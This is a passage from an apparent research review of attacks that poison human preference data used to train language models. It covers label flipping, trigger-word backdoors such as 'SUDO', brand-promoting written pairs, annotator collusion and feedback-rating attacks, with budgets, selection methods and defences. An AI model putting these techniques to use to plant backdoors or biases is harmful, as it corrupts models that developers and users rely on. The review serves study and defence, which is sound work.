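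The chatbot result is the most striking but also the least certain. Wu and colleagues ran that experiment only once, because it needed so much computing, and ran the others five times. The safety dataset also draws on a limited set of prompts and responses, so the same response often appears in many pairs. The attacker could therefore flip many comparisons involving text identical to the target, and the reward model hardly had to generalise. A dataset in which every response is different might require more flips. *SAFER* (2025), a later paper on reward models, repeats the 0.3% figure without these caveats. It also attributes the figure to both kinds of attack, although the gradient-based method was too slow to run on the language model.

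To test whether a poisoned reward model would change a chatbot's responses, Wu and colleagues also trained a chatbot with RLHF on the poisoned scores. They chose a target response at random, which the chatbot would otherwise have given less than 1% of the time. The chatbot gave it 93% of the time when the attacker had flipped 1% of the labels, 93.5% at 3% and 99% at 5%. Reinforcement learning weakened the attack only slightly. The chatbot was based on LLaMA-7B, a model from early 2023 that is small and old by current standards, and the results don't show how the attack would affect a much larger model.

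None of the attacks reduced the reward models' accuracy on ordinary pairs by much. Wu and colleagues argue that even a drop of more than 10 percentage points might not arouse suspicion, because developers expect people to disagree about preferences.

### What the attacker needed to know

Attackers lost little effectiveness by not knowing the model's design. In the robot tasks, gradient-based attacks calculated on a network half as wide as the real one worked about as well as those calculated on the real design. In the Atari games, the best gradient-based attack used compressed images and a substitute network.

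The rank-by-distance attack often did as well as the gradient-based attack, or better, with less information. It matched the gradient-based attack in the robot tasks at budgets of 1% to 5% and at promotion in the Atari games, and beat it on Amazon reviews when the reward model was a neural network. When the reward model was a simpler linear one, the gradient-based attack did slightly better, but both attacks had to flip 10% of the labels for complete success, twice as many as for the neural network. No single method was best in every experiment, so a developer who tests a system against only one could easily underestimate the danger.

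In the chatbot experiment, Wu and colleagues compared two versions of the rank-by-distance attack. Both relied on a trained model, either for its scores or its internal descriptions. An attacker without such a model could probably have found many of the same pairs by searching for repeated text.

The attack's success also fell surprisingly slowly as the attacker saw less of the dataset, even though they could then flip only the labels they saw. But Wu and colleagues tested this only in the robot and Atari tasks. In the chatbot and Amazon experiments, the attacker always saw the whole dataset, which puts that attacker at level 3 or above on the knowledge scale.

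### Making answers longer

An attacker may want to change a chatbot's general style instead of promoting one response. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *RLHFPoison*, tried to make answers longer, which raises costs because many AI companies charge by the token (a word or part of a word). They used a version of the same safety dataset with about 330,000 entries. Their attack chooses labels in three steps:

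1. Find every pair in which the shorter response won.
2. Score both responses in each of these pairs with an honest reward model, and keep the pairs with the smallest gaps, up to 25% of the dataset.
3. Among these, flip the pairs with the greatest difference in length, up to 5% of the dataset.

The second step is meant to hide the attack. As shown earlier, a flip changes the loss by the gap between the two scores, so flipping a pair with a small gap barely changes what the reward model learns about safety. The table shows the effect on LLaMA-7B after RLHF.

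| Labels flipped | Average length in tokens | Answers longer than the honest model's | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63 | – | 7.4% |
| 5%, at random among pairs where the shorter response won | 74 | 57% | 13.7% |
| 5%, using all three steps | 86 | 73% | 9.9% |
| 5%, without the second step | 116 | 82% | 16.7% |
| 5%, using a different model in the second step | 91 | 76% | 8.3% |

The attack that skipped the second step lengthened answers the most, and it needed no reward model, only the ability to read the dataset and count words. Knowledge of the reward model helped the attacker avoid a noticeable rise in harmful answers, but a publicly available model that detects harmful text did this at least as well.

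Every version that ranks pairs by length requires the attacker to see the whole dataset, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge is a worst case. An annotator who sees only their own pairs could still vote for any response that is much longer than the other response in the pair, but the paper doesn't test this.

Changing a general habit took far more labels than promoting a single response. Flipping 1% of the labels, or about 3,300, did not lengthen answers; the attack needed at least 3%. It worked similarly on LLaMA-13B and on the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, but on OPT-6.7B it lengthened the average answer by only about 12%, compared with 36% on LLaMA-7B. Kusaka and colleagues later lengthened answers with fewer flips under DPO, as described above. The method also works for other habits. When Wang and colleagues flipped 5% of the labels to favour exclamation marks, the share of answers containing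 them rose from 1.7% to 76%.

They also showed that an annotator who can't edit prompts can plant a backdoor, as long as the trigger is already in the data. They flipped labels only on questions that begin with "How". Answers to those questions became 24% longer on average, but answers to other questions also became 14% longer. An ordinary word is harder for a developer to spot than a strange code word, but in this experiment its effect spread much more to prompts without the trigger.

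### Making a model generally harmful

The most demanding goal is to undo safety training across every topic. Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, tested this on models trained with DPO, using 42,537 pairs from HH-RLHF. They first trained a model on the original labels, then flipped the labels on the pairs with the largest margins, where the model most strongly favored the response labeled as better. Flipping these pairs adds the most to the loss. Wang and colleagues had looked for the smallest margins because they wanted to leave safety intact.

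Even with this choice, the attacker had to flip about 25% of the labels, or more than 10,000. Random flipping took 50% to have the same effect, so knowing the model halved the number of flips needed. But Pathmanathan and colleagues consider 25% impractical for a real attacker. Wu and colleagues' chatbot experiment took only about 90 labels. This difference fits the mathematics, in which promoting one answer is much easier than controlling a whole policy. But the two experiments also differ in training method and measure of success, so the ratio between their label counts doesn't precisely measure the extra difficulty.

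Knowledge of the model's design seems to matter more here than in Wu and colleagues' robot tasks. Pathmanathan and colleagues ranked the pairs by margin for three language models. The top 0.5% of pairs for Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B overlapped by 22%, and the top 0.5% for Llama 2 7B had almost no overlap with either. An attacker who ranked the pairs with the wrong model would therefore flip mostly different pairs than one who used the right model. The attack might still work, because Yang and colleagues found in small tests that different sets of flips can have similar effects.

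### Filtering out false labels

Wu and colleagues tested several existing defences, most of them designed for models that sort inputs into categories. Spectral outlier removal deletes pairs that stand out along the direction in which a model's internal representations vary most. High-loss removal trains a reward model once, deletes the pairs it fits worst, and trains again. Wu and colleagues let this defence delete one and a half times as many pairs as the attacker had flipped, although a real developer wouldn't know how many were flipped. ALIBI limits the influence of any single label by adding random noise to the labels, then using Bayesian inference to estimate the true ones.

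| Task | Spectral outlier removal | High-loss removal | ALIBI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of chatbot answers | No real effect | No real effect | No real effect |
| Hopper and Walker2D | Usually little effect | Usually little effect | Clearly helped |
| Reacher | Usually little effect | Usually little effect | Little effect |
| Atari games | Generally ineffective | Helped somewhat | Helped somewhat, most consistently |
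| Amazon reviews | Little effect | Little effect | Helped most |

On Amazon reviews with 10% of the labels flipped, ALIBI cut the success rate of promotion attacks from 100% to about 60%, and the success rate of demotion attacks to about 40%. In the chatbot experiment, the attack's success rate stayed close to 100% against every defence, with only 0.3% of labels flipped.

Removing high-loss pairs has the same weakness as Dr. DPO, described above, because false labels no longer have a high loss once a model has learned them. Wang and colleagues' attack also avoids this filter by flipping pairs whose two scores are nearly equal. The loss on these pairs is about 0.69 whichever response the label favours, so the flip is hard to detect this way. When Wang and colleagues deleted the 5% of pairs with the highest loss, answers were still 22% longer than the honest model's, compared with 36% without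 the filter, and the share of harmful answers rose from 9.9% to 12%.

Pathmanathan and colleagues also found that spectral and high-loss removal missed most of the poisoned data in language models. Deleting the 10% of pairs with the lowest loss caught about 60% of the poisoned pairs when the attacker had chosen them by margin, but worked poorly when the attacker had chosen them in other ways. A developer would have to guess how the attacker chose the pairs to pick the right filter.

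*SAFER* proposes a more specific search for the preference labels that most affect a reward model's judgments about safety. It uses sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features that people can interpret. A developer can use the results to clean a dataset, and an attacker can use them to choose which labels to flip.

Defences designed for deliberate flips, such as the trimming methods described above, can also make a model worse. In tests on three datasets, Yang and colleagues found that their methods that penalise moving away from the reference weights beat ordinary DPO when the attacker flipped 20% to 30% of the labels. With fewer flips, the distortion from the defence could outweigh the damage from the attack. Most of the successful attacks on language models described here used 5% or less.

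### How much of a dataset a few annotators control

A developer can also limit how many labels an attacker submits. Wu and colleagues point out that only 70 annotators labeled the roughly 330,000 entries in the safety dataset. If they shared the work equally, any four of them labeled nearly 6% of the entries, which is more than most of the attacks above needed.

According to *BeaverTails* (2023), the paper that introduced the dataset, these annotators were full-time workers at a professional labeling company, which sent its work to the researchers in batches for checking. *Safe RLHF* (2023) adds that the 70 annotators were those who passed an assessment, out of about 200 candidates. An attacker would have had to get hired and pass the assessment, or bribe someone who had. Anthropic screened workers less for its 2022 dataset. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), its researchers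 banned a few workers whose work was very poor, but otherwise did not filter workers by agreement or other direct measures of label quality. They hoped that a large, varied dataset would be as useful as a smaller, more carefully checked one.

Wu and colleagues recommend spreading the work over many annotators, collecting several labels for each pair, and taking the majority. Suppose that three annotators label each pair and that each of them is an attacker with probability *p* = 4/70, independently of the others. The chance that attackers hold a majority on a random pair is

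3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³ ≈ 0.009

Majority voting among three annotators per pair therefore reduces the attackers' control from nearly 6% of the pairs to about 1%. With five annotators, it falls to about 0.2%. This requires three or five times as much labeling, or a smaller dataset.

An attacker's influence also depends on the size of the annotator pool. For *Aegis2.0* (2025), a dataset of safe and unsafe conversations, 12 annotators gave each item at least three labels, and the majority decided. If two of the 12 were attackers and three people labeled each item, both attackers would label the same item 4.5% of the time. The project also audited 10% to 15% of its data, which might catch careless attackers. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) describes a later version of the safety dataset that Wu and colleagues used. Just over 28 people annotated it together with AI. If 28 annotators split the work equally,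 a single attacker among them would handle 3.6% of the pairs.

The 1% figure also assumes that honest annotators always agree. In practice they don't, and *Safe RLHF* describes complete agreement as neither achievable nor affordable. When two honest annotators disagree, a lone attacker casts the deciding vote. With four attackers among 70 annotators, about 15% of pairs have exactly one attacker. The next table assumes that each honest annotator gives the right label with a fixed probability, independently of the others, and that attackers always give the wrong one. It shows how many percentage points the attackers add to the share of pairs that end up with the wrong label.

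| Accuracy of honest annotators | One annotator per pair | Majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5.7 | 0.9 |
| 95% | 5.4 | 2.3 |
| 80% | 4.6 | 4.7 |

When honest annotators are 80% accurate, voting still halves their errors, from 20% to about 10%, but it gives no protection against the attackers. People's preferences often differ, so a developer who relies on majority voting should first measure how much the annotators agree.

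### Annotators who choose their items

The calculation also assumes that the developer assigns pairs at random. If attackers wanted to flip 90 particular pairs out of 30,000, as in the chatbot experiment, four attackers among 70 annotators would receive about five of those pairs with one annotator per pair, and would be the majority on fewer than one of the 90 on average with three. They might still do some damage with other pairs, especially if the target response appears many times.

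If annotators can choose their items, two attackers can each label all 90 pairs and win every vote. Those 90 labels would be only 7% of an annotator's normal share of about 1,290. Workers can effectively choose items by skipping tasks until the right ones appear. One person with several accounts could carry out the same attack alone, which also breaks the assumption that annotators act independently.

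Developers can try to learn which annotators to trust. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that gives each annotator a trust value *α* and multiplies the gap between the reward model's two scores by it before predicting that annotator's label. Training adjusts the trust values along with the reward model. A reliable annotator's value becomes positive, a random annotator's tends towards zero, and a consistent liar's becomes negative, so the liar's labels count in reverse. The method doesn't need several labels for the same pair. But reversing every score and every trust value leaves all the predictions unchanged, so the method can settle on the reverse of the true preferences unless most annotators are reliable. When most were reliable, it found the right direction in about 99% of synthetic tests. It also outperformed three other methods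 on four simulated control tasks, but Hosseini and colleagues did not test it on a language model.

Methods that combine several labels for each item can also weight annotators by reliability. *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (2026) tested some of these methods on Dopanim, a dataset of animal photographs, after replacing up to half the annotators' labels with random labels. Their advantage over majority voting grew with the number of annotators whose labels were randomized.

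Both tests involved annotators who were unreliable throughout. An annotator who lied on 90 of 1,290 labels would be honest on 93% of them, and would probably earn a high trust value.

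## Experiments that add written comparisons to public datasets

Some preference datasets come from forums, where anyone can post. Stanford Human Preferences (SHP), for example, pairs Reddit replies and uses readers' votes to decide which one people preferred. Unlike an annotator who flips labels, an attacker who writes prompts and responses can introduce a trigger that appears in no honest pair and write the answers they want a model to imitate. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) consider it impractical for any single organisation to fully vet the public data it uses.

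### How a written pair changes a chatbot's answers

In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) followed written pairs through each stage of training. Their attacker wants a chatbot to mention a chosen target and either praise or criticise it. They tested praise and criticism of six targets (Antifa, Coca-Cola, Pfizer, Planned Parenthood, refugees and Shell) on two datasets, 24 cases in total. The attacker takes prompts from the dataset, has a language model rewrite the preferred answers to mention the target in the wanted tone, and then adds three kinds of pair.

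| Preferred answer | Other answer | Added to SHP | Added to HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions the target in the wanted tone | The losing answer from the original pair | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Mentions the target in the wanted tone | Mentions it in the opposite tone | 750 | 500 |
| The losing answer from the original pair | Mentions the target in the opposite tone | 750 | 500 |

The additions came to 1% of the 349,000 pairs in SHP and 4.6% of the 44,000 helpfulness pairs in HH-RLHF. They affect the chatbot in three steps:

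1. The developer fine-tunes the chatbot to imitate preferred answers. Some of these are now the attacker's, so the chatbot starts to mention the target occasionally.
2. The developer trains a reward model on all the pairs, and it learns to give the wanted mentions high scores.
3. The chatbot writes 32 answers to each prompt, the reward model picks the one with the highest score, and the developer trains the chatbot on the picks. Baumgärtner and colleagues ran this step three times.

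The reward models were easy to poison. In 95% of comparisons on HH-RLHF, the poisoned models scored an answer that praised the target above the answer people had originally preferred, compared with 31% for an honestly trained reward model. No training pair had compared these two answers directly. Accuracy on honest pairs did not fall, so a developer who checked only that would have missed the poisoning.

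The third step can still fail, because a reward model can only reward answers that the chatbot writes. If the chatbot mentions the target in one answer out of 10,000, the chance that at least one of 32 answers mentions it is only 0.3%, so the poisoned reward model almost never has a mention to pick. If the chatbot mentions the target in 1% of its answers, the chance is 28%. If the reward model then always picks an answer with a mention, and the chatbot learns to mention the target in 28% of its answers, the next round will produce at least one mention for nearly every prompt. A small difference in how often the chatbot mentions the target at the start can therefore decide whether the attack works.

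The team counted an attack as successful if the wanted mentions increased from round to round and reached at least 10% of answers. By this measure, 18 of the 24 attacks succeeded. In ten of the 12 attacks that sought praise, the chatbot ended up praising the target in at least 95% of its answers, but criticism never became that common. The attack worked every time the fine-tuned chatbot already produced the wanted mention in more than 5.3% of its answers. With one exception, it failed whenever the reward model ranked the wanted mention above the original good answer less than 82.8% of the time. These thresholds come from a single chatbot, Google's FLAN-T5 XXL with 11 billion parameters, and could be quite different for another.

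This attacker needs only a sample of the public dataset and a good language model to write the pairs, which corresponds to level 2 on the knowledge scale. But the experiment also lets the attacker set the labels. On Reddit, the attacker's reply would have to get more votes than the other reply, so the attacker would need to write something popular or control enough accounts. People would also soon notice a successful attack, because the chatbot would praise Coca-Cola in 95% of its answers.

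Baumgärtner and colleagues suggest using separate data sources for fine-tuning and for the reward model. When they used a clean reward model to select among the poisoned chatbots' answers, few of the selected answers mentioned the target until most of the available answers did.

### A trigger for harmful answers

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, studied an attacker who writes prompts and labels but not responses. The attacker adds a trigger word, "SUDO", to harmful requests and marks the more harmful of the model's two answers as better. The attacker wants a chatbot that obeys any harmful request containing the word and otherwise behaves safely. To simulate this, Rando and Tramèr took the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, which has about 42,500 pairs, added the trigger to randomly chosen prompts, and reversed the labels for those prompts.

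Poisoning 0.5% of the pairs, or 212, was enough to corrupt the reward model. On prompts with the trigger, a 7-billion-parameter reward model scored the safer answer higher in 43% of pairs, down from 73%. The chatbots, based on Llama 2 7B and 13B, acquired the backdoor only when the attacker poisoned 5% of the pairs, or about 2,100. In the paper's sample answers from models with 4% poisoning, the chatbots still refuse or deflect requests that contain the trigger.

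Other papers sometimes give a lower figure than Rando and Tramèr's own, which is at least 5%. Pathmanathan and colleagues, whose label-flipping attack without a trigger needed 25% of the data, also tested backdoors. The published version of their work, *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?* (2025), gives the requirement for PPO (proximal policy optimization, the reinforcement learning algorithm that Rando and Tramèr used) as "at least 4%" in one place and 3–4% in another. Rando and Tramèr report 4% only for the reward model. Their attack with 3% worked only when they ran reinforcement learning over the data twice or limited the attack to one topic, murder, and the murder backdoor had little effect on other harmful topics.

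Even the 5% figure comes from an attack that put the poisoned answers in the supervised fine-tuning data as well as the preference data. Rando and Tramèr did this for simplicity. They state that the attack also works with clean fine-tuning data, but a more recent study casts doubt on this.

### Poisoning more than one stage

Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, poisoned the fine-tuning data and the preference data separately and then together. They used Llama 3 8B and three sizes of Qwen3, with the sentence "I need an honest answer, no games" as the trigger. The fine-tuning data included 4,500 refusals, some of which the attacker replaced with harmful answers to triggered requests. The preference data came from the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF. The attacker chose examples at random and so didn't need a copy of the model.

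Poisoning 90 examples, or 2% of the refusals, made the fine-tuned model obey more than 90% of triggered requests. Preference training on clean data then reduced that rate almost to zero. The table shows the success rates after preference training, with DPO figures for Qwen3 1.7B.

| Method | Poisoned refusals | Poisoned preference pairs | Triggered requests obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Up to 4% | None | 0% |
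| DPO | None | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| DPO | None | 2% | 100% |
| DPO | 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| DPO | 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |
| PPO | 2% | None | Near zero |
| PPO | None | 5% | Near zero |
| PPO | 2% | 5% | High for the larger models, none for Qwen3 1.7B |

The PPO results fit the explanation above. Poisoned fine-tuning makes the model write harmful answers to triggered requests, and the poisoned reward model then gives those answers high scores, so PPO preserves this behavior. Without poisoned fine-tuning, the model rarely writes harmful answers that the poisoned reward model would score highly. Rando and Tramèr's success at 5% may therefore have depended on the poison in their fine-tuning data, although they used different models and a different trigger.

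Sanderson and colleagues conclude that an attacker with a fixed budget of 1.5% does better by splitting it between fine-tuning and DPO. But they add percentages of datasets that differ greatly in size. If they used all of the roughly 42,500 preference pairs, the split attack used about 450 examples (23 refusals and 425 pairs), while the attack on DPO alone used about 640. Splitting was therefore even more efficient than their comparison implies. They also describe the combination of 2% of the fine-tuning data and 0.5% of the DPO data as a larger budget that achieved less, but it would be only about 300 examples.

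The two halves of the attack have to share a trigger. When two attackers used different triggers in the fine-tuning and DPO data, a request containing both triggers had much the same effect as one containing only the DPO trigger. The order of training also mattered. A round of clean DPO between fine-tuning and PPO largely suppressed the fine-tuning backdoor, and PPO with a poisoned reward model did not restore it. A backdoor planted during DPO did survive this kind of PPO.

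### Preferring an answer without writing it

A chatbot trained with DPO can also learn to prefer a kind of answer that it doesn't usually write. Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, poisoned 10% of the pairs in a DPO run on HH-RLHF. Each poisoned pair had a prompt about AI, a preferred answer that was negative about AI, and a rejected answer that gave similar information without the negativity. After training, Pythia-2.8B and Qwen2.5-7B both gave the negative answer the higher probability in about 99% of the poisoned pairs. On new prompts about AI, however, Pythia wrote negative answers only 30% of the time and Qwen 7%, compared with 1% for each before the attack.

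Wu, Hong and colleagues suggest that this happens because DPO trains the chatbot to widen the gap between the probabilities of two answers, not to make the preferred one more likely. Suppose the log probabilities start at −50 for the preferred, negative answer and −45 for the other. If training moves them to −52 and −65, the negative answer goes from 5 behind to 13 ahead and the loss falls. But the chatbot is now about seven times less likely to write the negative answer, because its log probability fell by 2. The results may also partly reflect poor generalisation, since the 99% figure comes from the training pairs and the other two come from new prompts.

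Sanderson and colleagues achieved 100% success with 2% poisoning, and the contrast with the BenchDoor attack shows how much the attacker's goal matters. Their trigger was a fixed sentence, and the model only had to obey a request it would otherwise refuse. The BenchDoor attack required the model to recognise a topic and volunteer an opinion.

### Random and informed choices

The clearest test of how much knowledge helps an attacker compares two attackers who can poison the same number of pairs, one choosing them at random and the other using a model to choose them. Pathmanathan and colleagues ran this comparison for backdoors planted through DPO. As in their label-flipping attack, the informed attacker trains a model on the clean dataset and poisons the pairs with the largest margins. The table shows GPT-4's ratings, from one to five, of how harmful Llama 2 7B's answers to triggered requests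 were after two and five passes through the training data.

| Pairs poisoned | Random, two passes | Informed, two passes | Random, five passes | Informed, five passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.99 | 1.79 | 2.30 | 2.28 |
| 0.5% | 1.99 | 2.09 | 2.26 | 3.42 |
| 1% | 1.98 | 2.50 | 2.20 | 3.46 |
| 4% | 2.45 | 4.18 | 3.43 | 4.24 |
| 5% | 2.93 | 3.98 | 2.93 | 4.32 |

After five training passes, an informed attacker who used a model to choose which 0.5% of the pairs to poison did about as much damage as an uninformed one who poisoned 4% at random. The informed attacker therefore needed about 212 pairs instead of about 1,700. This advantage depended on long training, because the informed attack at 0.5% had barely any effect after two passes. The advantage was also smaller on the team's other measure, which used scores from an honestly trained reward model and showed somewhat less damage from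 the informed attack at 0.5% than from the random one at 4%.

The abstract of the paper cites 0.5% for DPO and 4% for PPO as evidence that DPO is more vulnerable, but the DPO figure comes from an informed attacker and the PPO figure from a random one. With random choices, the attack on Llama 2 7B needed roughly 4% under DPO as well, which is close to Rando and Tramèr's 5% for PPO. Sanderson and colleagues' results are better evidence that DPO is easier to poison, because they used random choices for both methods. Their attacks needed at most 2% for DPO, while 5% failed for PPO when the fine-tuning data was clean.

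Rando and Tramèr also tested an informed attacker, who used a clean reward model to find the pairs with the largest difference in harmfulness. They concluded that this attack was about as effective as choosing pairs at random. At 0.5% poisoning, the informed attacker reduced the reward model's accuracy on triggered prompts less than the random one did, to 49% instead of 43%. At 3% the informed attacker reduced it more, to 29% instead of 38%, and at 5% there was no difference.

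The informed attack on DPO requires level 4 knowledge and the ability to alter any pair in the dataset. A forum user can't edit other people's posts, so they would have to submit altered copies of the best pairs. A search for near-duplicates might find these copies.

Someone who writes their own pairs can instead draft many and submit the most effective ones. Jian and Yang (2026) did this in *DPOison-VL* for models that answer questions about images. Their attacker can download the model that the developer will start from but doesn't know the developer's other training data. The attacker calculates how each draft would change the model's weights and keeps those that would most reduce the correct answer's lead over the wrong one. At the start of DPO every margin is zero, so the drafts' effects on the weights differ only in direction, which the attacker can calculate without first training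 a model on the clean dataset.

In this kind of attack, the attacker makes changes to the images that are too small for people to see. Checking the labels would not stop it, because the preferred answer in each pair really is better. One attack aimed to make the model identify Donald Trump as Joe Biden in unaltered photographs. The most successful attack worked on 98% of test images with 2% of the training data poisoned.

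### Differences between models and triggers

An attack that works on one model may fail on another. In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) tested 21 models with DPO. In one set of experiments, they poisoned 3% of HH-RLHF. They used GPT-4o-mini to add a mention of Tesla, Trump, Starbucks or immigration to the preferred answers, and they added the trigger "What do you think?" to the prompts. The attacker needed some existing pairs and access to a language model, but no knowledge of the model under attack. The table shows how much the trigger raised the rate of mentions, in percentage points averaged over the four targets.

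| Model family | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 31 (7B) | 78 (14B) |
| Llama 2 | 67 (7B) | 12 (13B) |
| Yi-1.5 | 2 (6B) | 1 (9B) |

Larger models were more vulnerable in one family and much less vulnerable in another, so a larger model isn't necessarily safer. The largest models tested had 14 billion parameters, so the results don't show how the attack would affect the much larger models in use today.

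The choice of trigger mattered at least as much as the choice of model. On Llama 3 8B, "What do you think?" raised mentions of Tesla by 6 percentage points, "please" by 7, "energy saving mode" by 94 and "SUDO" by 97. Phrases that look out of place generally worked better, perhaps because unpoisoned prompts rarely contain them. An attacker needs no inside knowledge to choose an odd phrase over a natural one, and in this experiment that choice made a bigger difference than most of the informed selection methods above. However, an odd phrase is also easier for a developer to find.

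In a second set of experiments, the attacker poisoned 5% of UltraFeedback, a dataset in which each answer has separate scores for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and following instructions. The attacker reversed the preference on one of these qualities, choosing pairs of answers with similar overall quality so that the reversal would be hard to notice. Helpfulness fell by 21% to 58% when the trigger was present, but honesty never fell by more than 12%.

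Some backdoors also responded to triggers that the attacker never used. When the poisoned prompts gave the current year as 2024 or 2025 and the clean ones gave 2022 or 2023, Llama 3 8B's helpfulness score fell from about 63 to 27 on the poisoned years. It was also low for 2026 (28) and 2027 (32), though neither year appeared in the training data. A developer who removes the known trigger from a test set could therefore miss related ones.

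Changing the training method made a modest difference. On HH-RLHF, quality dropped by an average of 30 points with DPO and 23 with IPO, a variant designed to reduce overfitting. It dropped by 29 with rDPO, which corrects for labels flipped at random, so the correction offered almost no protection against deliberate poisoning.

### Share or count

A developer can weaken an attack by collecting more honest data if the attack's success depends on the share of comparisons that are poisoned. More honest data doesn't help if success depends on the number of poisoned comparisons, and a larger dataset may make things worse by giving attackers more places to contribute.

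The strongest evidence that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data comes from earlier stages of training. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each poisoned document contained a trigger followed by gibberish. The attack failed with 100 such documents, but with 250, every model learned to write gibberish after the trigger, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

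Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in supervised fine-tuning. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless the request contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the number of poisoned examples the attack needed, and experiments with GPT-3.5 Turbo gave similar results. But the added clean examples were all harmless instructions, and the number of honest refusals always equalled the number of poisoned examples, so they didn't test whether thousands more honest refusals would have weakened the backdoor.

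This result only partly applies to preference training. Souly and colleagues did not train on preferences or test whether their backdoors would survive the later stages of a chatbot's training. Sanderson and colleagues' experiments suggest that a backdoor from fine-tuning often wouldn't survive them unless the attacker also poisoned the preferences. A constant number of documents may therefore be enough to plant a backdoor but not to keep it in the model until release.

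The theory described earlier does predict that a preference attack needs a constant number of poisoned pairs, regardless of dataset size, if its trigger appears in no honest pair. An attacker who promotes a brand without a trigger has a harder task when honest pairs also mention that brand, because their labels can contradict the attacker's. In that case, more honest data on the same subject should weaken the attack, but more data on other subjects may not.

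Rando and Tramèr argue that the share of poisoned data matters more than the number of poisoned examples. With 3% poisoning and two passes of reinforcement learning, the chatbot was trained on poisoned prompts more times than with 5% and one pass, yet the backdoor was weaker. But the second pass only repeated the same prompts, so this doesn't show what would happen if the dataset grew. In a supervised fine-tuning test by Wu, Hong and colleagues, 100 distinct poisoned texts implanted a backdoor almost perfectly, whereas 200 training examples made by repeating or paraphrasing 50 texts mostly failed. The apparent effect of the share may therefore be partly due to the variety of poisoned examples.

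A more practical reason to expect the share to matter in reinforcement learning is that it can determine how often the chatbot trains on triggered prompts. Suppose an attacker has planted 250 triggered prompts and the developer draws 64,000 prompts at random for training. Triggered prompts will come up about 1,600 times if the dataset has 10,000 prompts, but only about 16 times if it has a million. A developer who instead goes through the whole dataset once will use each triggered prompt once, however large the dataset is. Rando and Tramèr's attack relies on the developer using the same prompts for both the reward model and the chatbot. If the developer writes new prompts for reinforcement learning, the triggered ones may never come up.

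Fu and colleagues measured the effect of the share more finely, from 0.01% to 5% of HH-RLHF. For mentions of Tesla by Llama 3 8B, they fitted the formula

ln *f* = 143.37*r* − 7.41

where *f* is the frequency of mentions and *r* is the poison share. Each additional percentage point of poison multiplies the frequency by about 4.2. They conclude that even a minimal amount of poison can change a model substantially, but the formula implies otherwise. It gives 0.06% with no poison, 0.07% with a share of 0.1%, 4.5% with 3% and 79% with 5%, so almost all of the effect comes from the last few percentage points. The fit is also unreliable for some models. For Qwen1.5 14B it predicts mentions in about 6% of answers at a share of 3%, where the main experiment found an increase of 65 percentage points.

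The dataset stayed the same size throughout, so doubling the share also doubled the count. The same is true of the main comparisons by Rando and Tramèr, Pathmanathan and colleagues, and Sanderson and colleagues. All of them report percentages, but none of those comparisons shows that the percentage matters rather than the count.

Baumgärtner and colleagues' two datasets allow a rough comparison of the effects of poison share and poison count. Poisoned pairs made up nearly five times as large a share of HH-RLHF as of SHP, but there were fewer of them (2,000 compared with 3,500). The poisoned reward models were about equally biased. They scored praise of the target above the original good answer 95% of the time on HH-RLHF and 91% on SHP, and criticism above it 80% and 89% of the time. The bias therefore seems to depend more on the count than on the share. However, an SHP reward model trained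 without poison already scored the rewritten answers higher more than 60% of the time, so the attacker had less to change on SHP.

A direct test of whether honest data dilutes an attack would keep the number of poisoned pairs fixed and vary the number of honest ones, adding first unrelated pairs and then pairs that contradict the attack. The closest evidence comes from an experiment with ordinary user feedback, described in the next section. Until someone runs the direct test for preference training, a developer can't safely assume that a larger dataset will protect a model from a backdoor.

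## Experiments with only the access of an ordinary user

The attackers in the experiments above could set labels on chosen pairs, and many could also write the answers. A person using a chat app can do neither. They type a prompt and click approve or disapprove on the answer the model writes. If they know that clicks feed into training, they are at level 1 on the knowledge scale. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hilel, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such a user could teach a model something new, rather than only encourage what it already says. The 2026 revision of the paper differs in places from the first version.

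### Rewarding an answer the model was led to give

Baumgärtner and colleagues' attacks could fail when the chatbot almost never wrote the wanted answer, because training can't reward an answer that never appears. Hilel and colleagues get around this obstacle in three steps:

1. The attacker writes a prompt that leads the model to give the wanted answer about half the time and an ordinary answer the rest of the time.
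2. The attacker approves the wanted answer when it appears and disapproves the ordinary one.
3. The developer trains on these ratings, and the model becomes more likely to give the wanted answer even when someone else asks a plain question.

The third step is surprising because the developer stores each rating with the prompt that produced the answer, so training might have taught the model only how to respond to the attacker's odd prompt. But the model uses the same weights for other users' prompts, so a change made for one prompt can carry over to another. No theorem predicts how far it will carry over, so the evidence is entirely experimental. In a stronger version of the attack, the attacker's prompt also contains the plain question that other users are likely to ask.

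The attacker doesn't need a copy of the model or the data, and can find out whether a prompt works by trying it. According to a 2026 workshop poster by Hilel, Bhagwat and colleagues, the eliciting prompt, the first step of the attack, got the wanted answer 68% of the time from Zephyr-7B, the open model used in most of the experiments. It did so 47% of the time with Qwen 2.5 and 43% with GPT-5, a commercial model from OpenAI.

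### Why the model has to be undecided

An attacker would teach the model very little by telling it to repeat the desired sentence and then approving the answer. Training raises the probability of approved answers, and the instruction already makes the probability of this one close to 100%.

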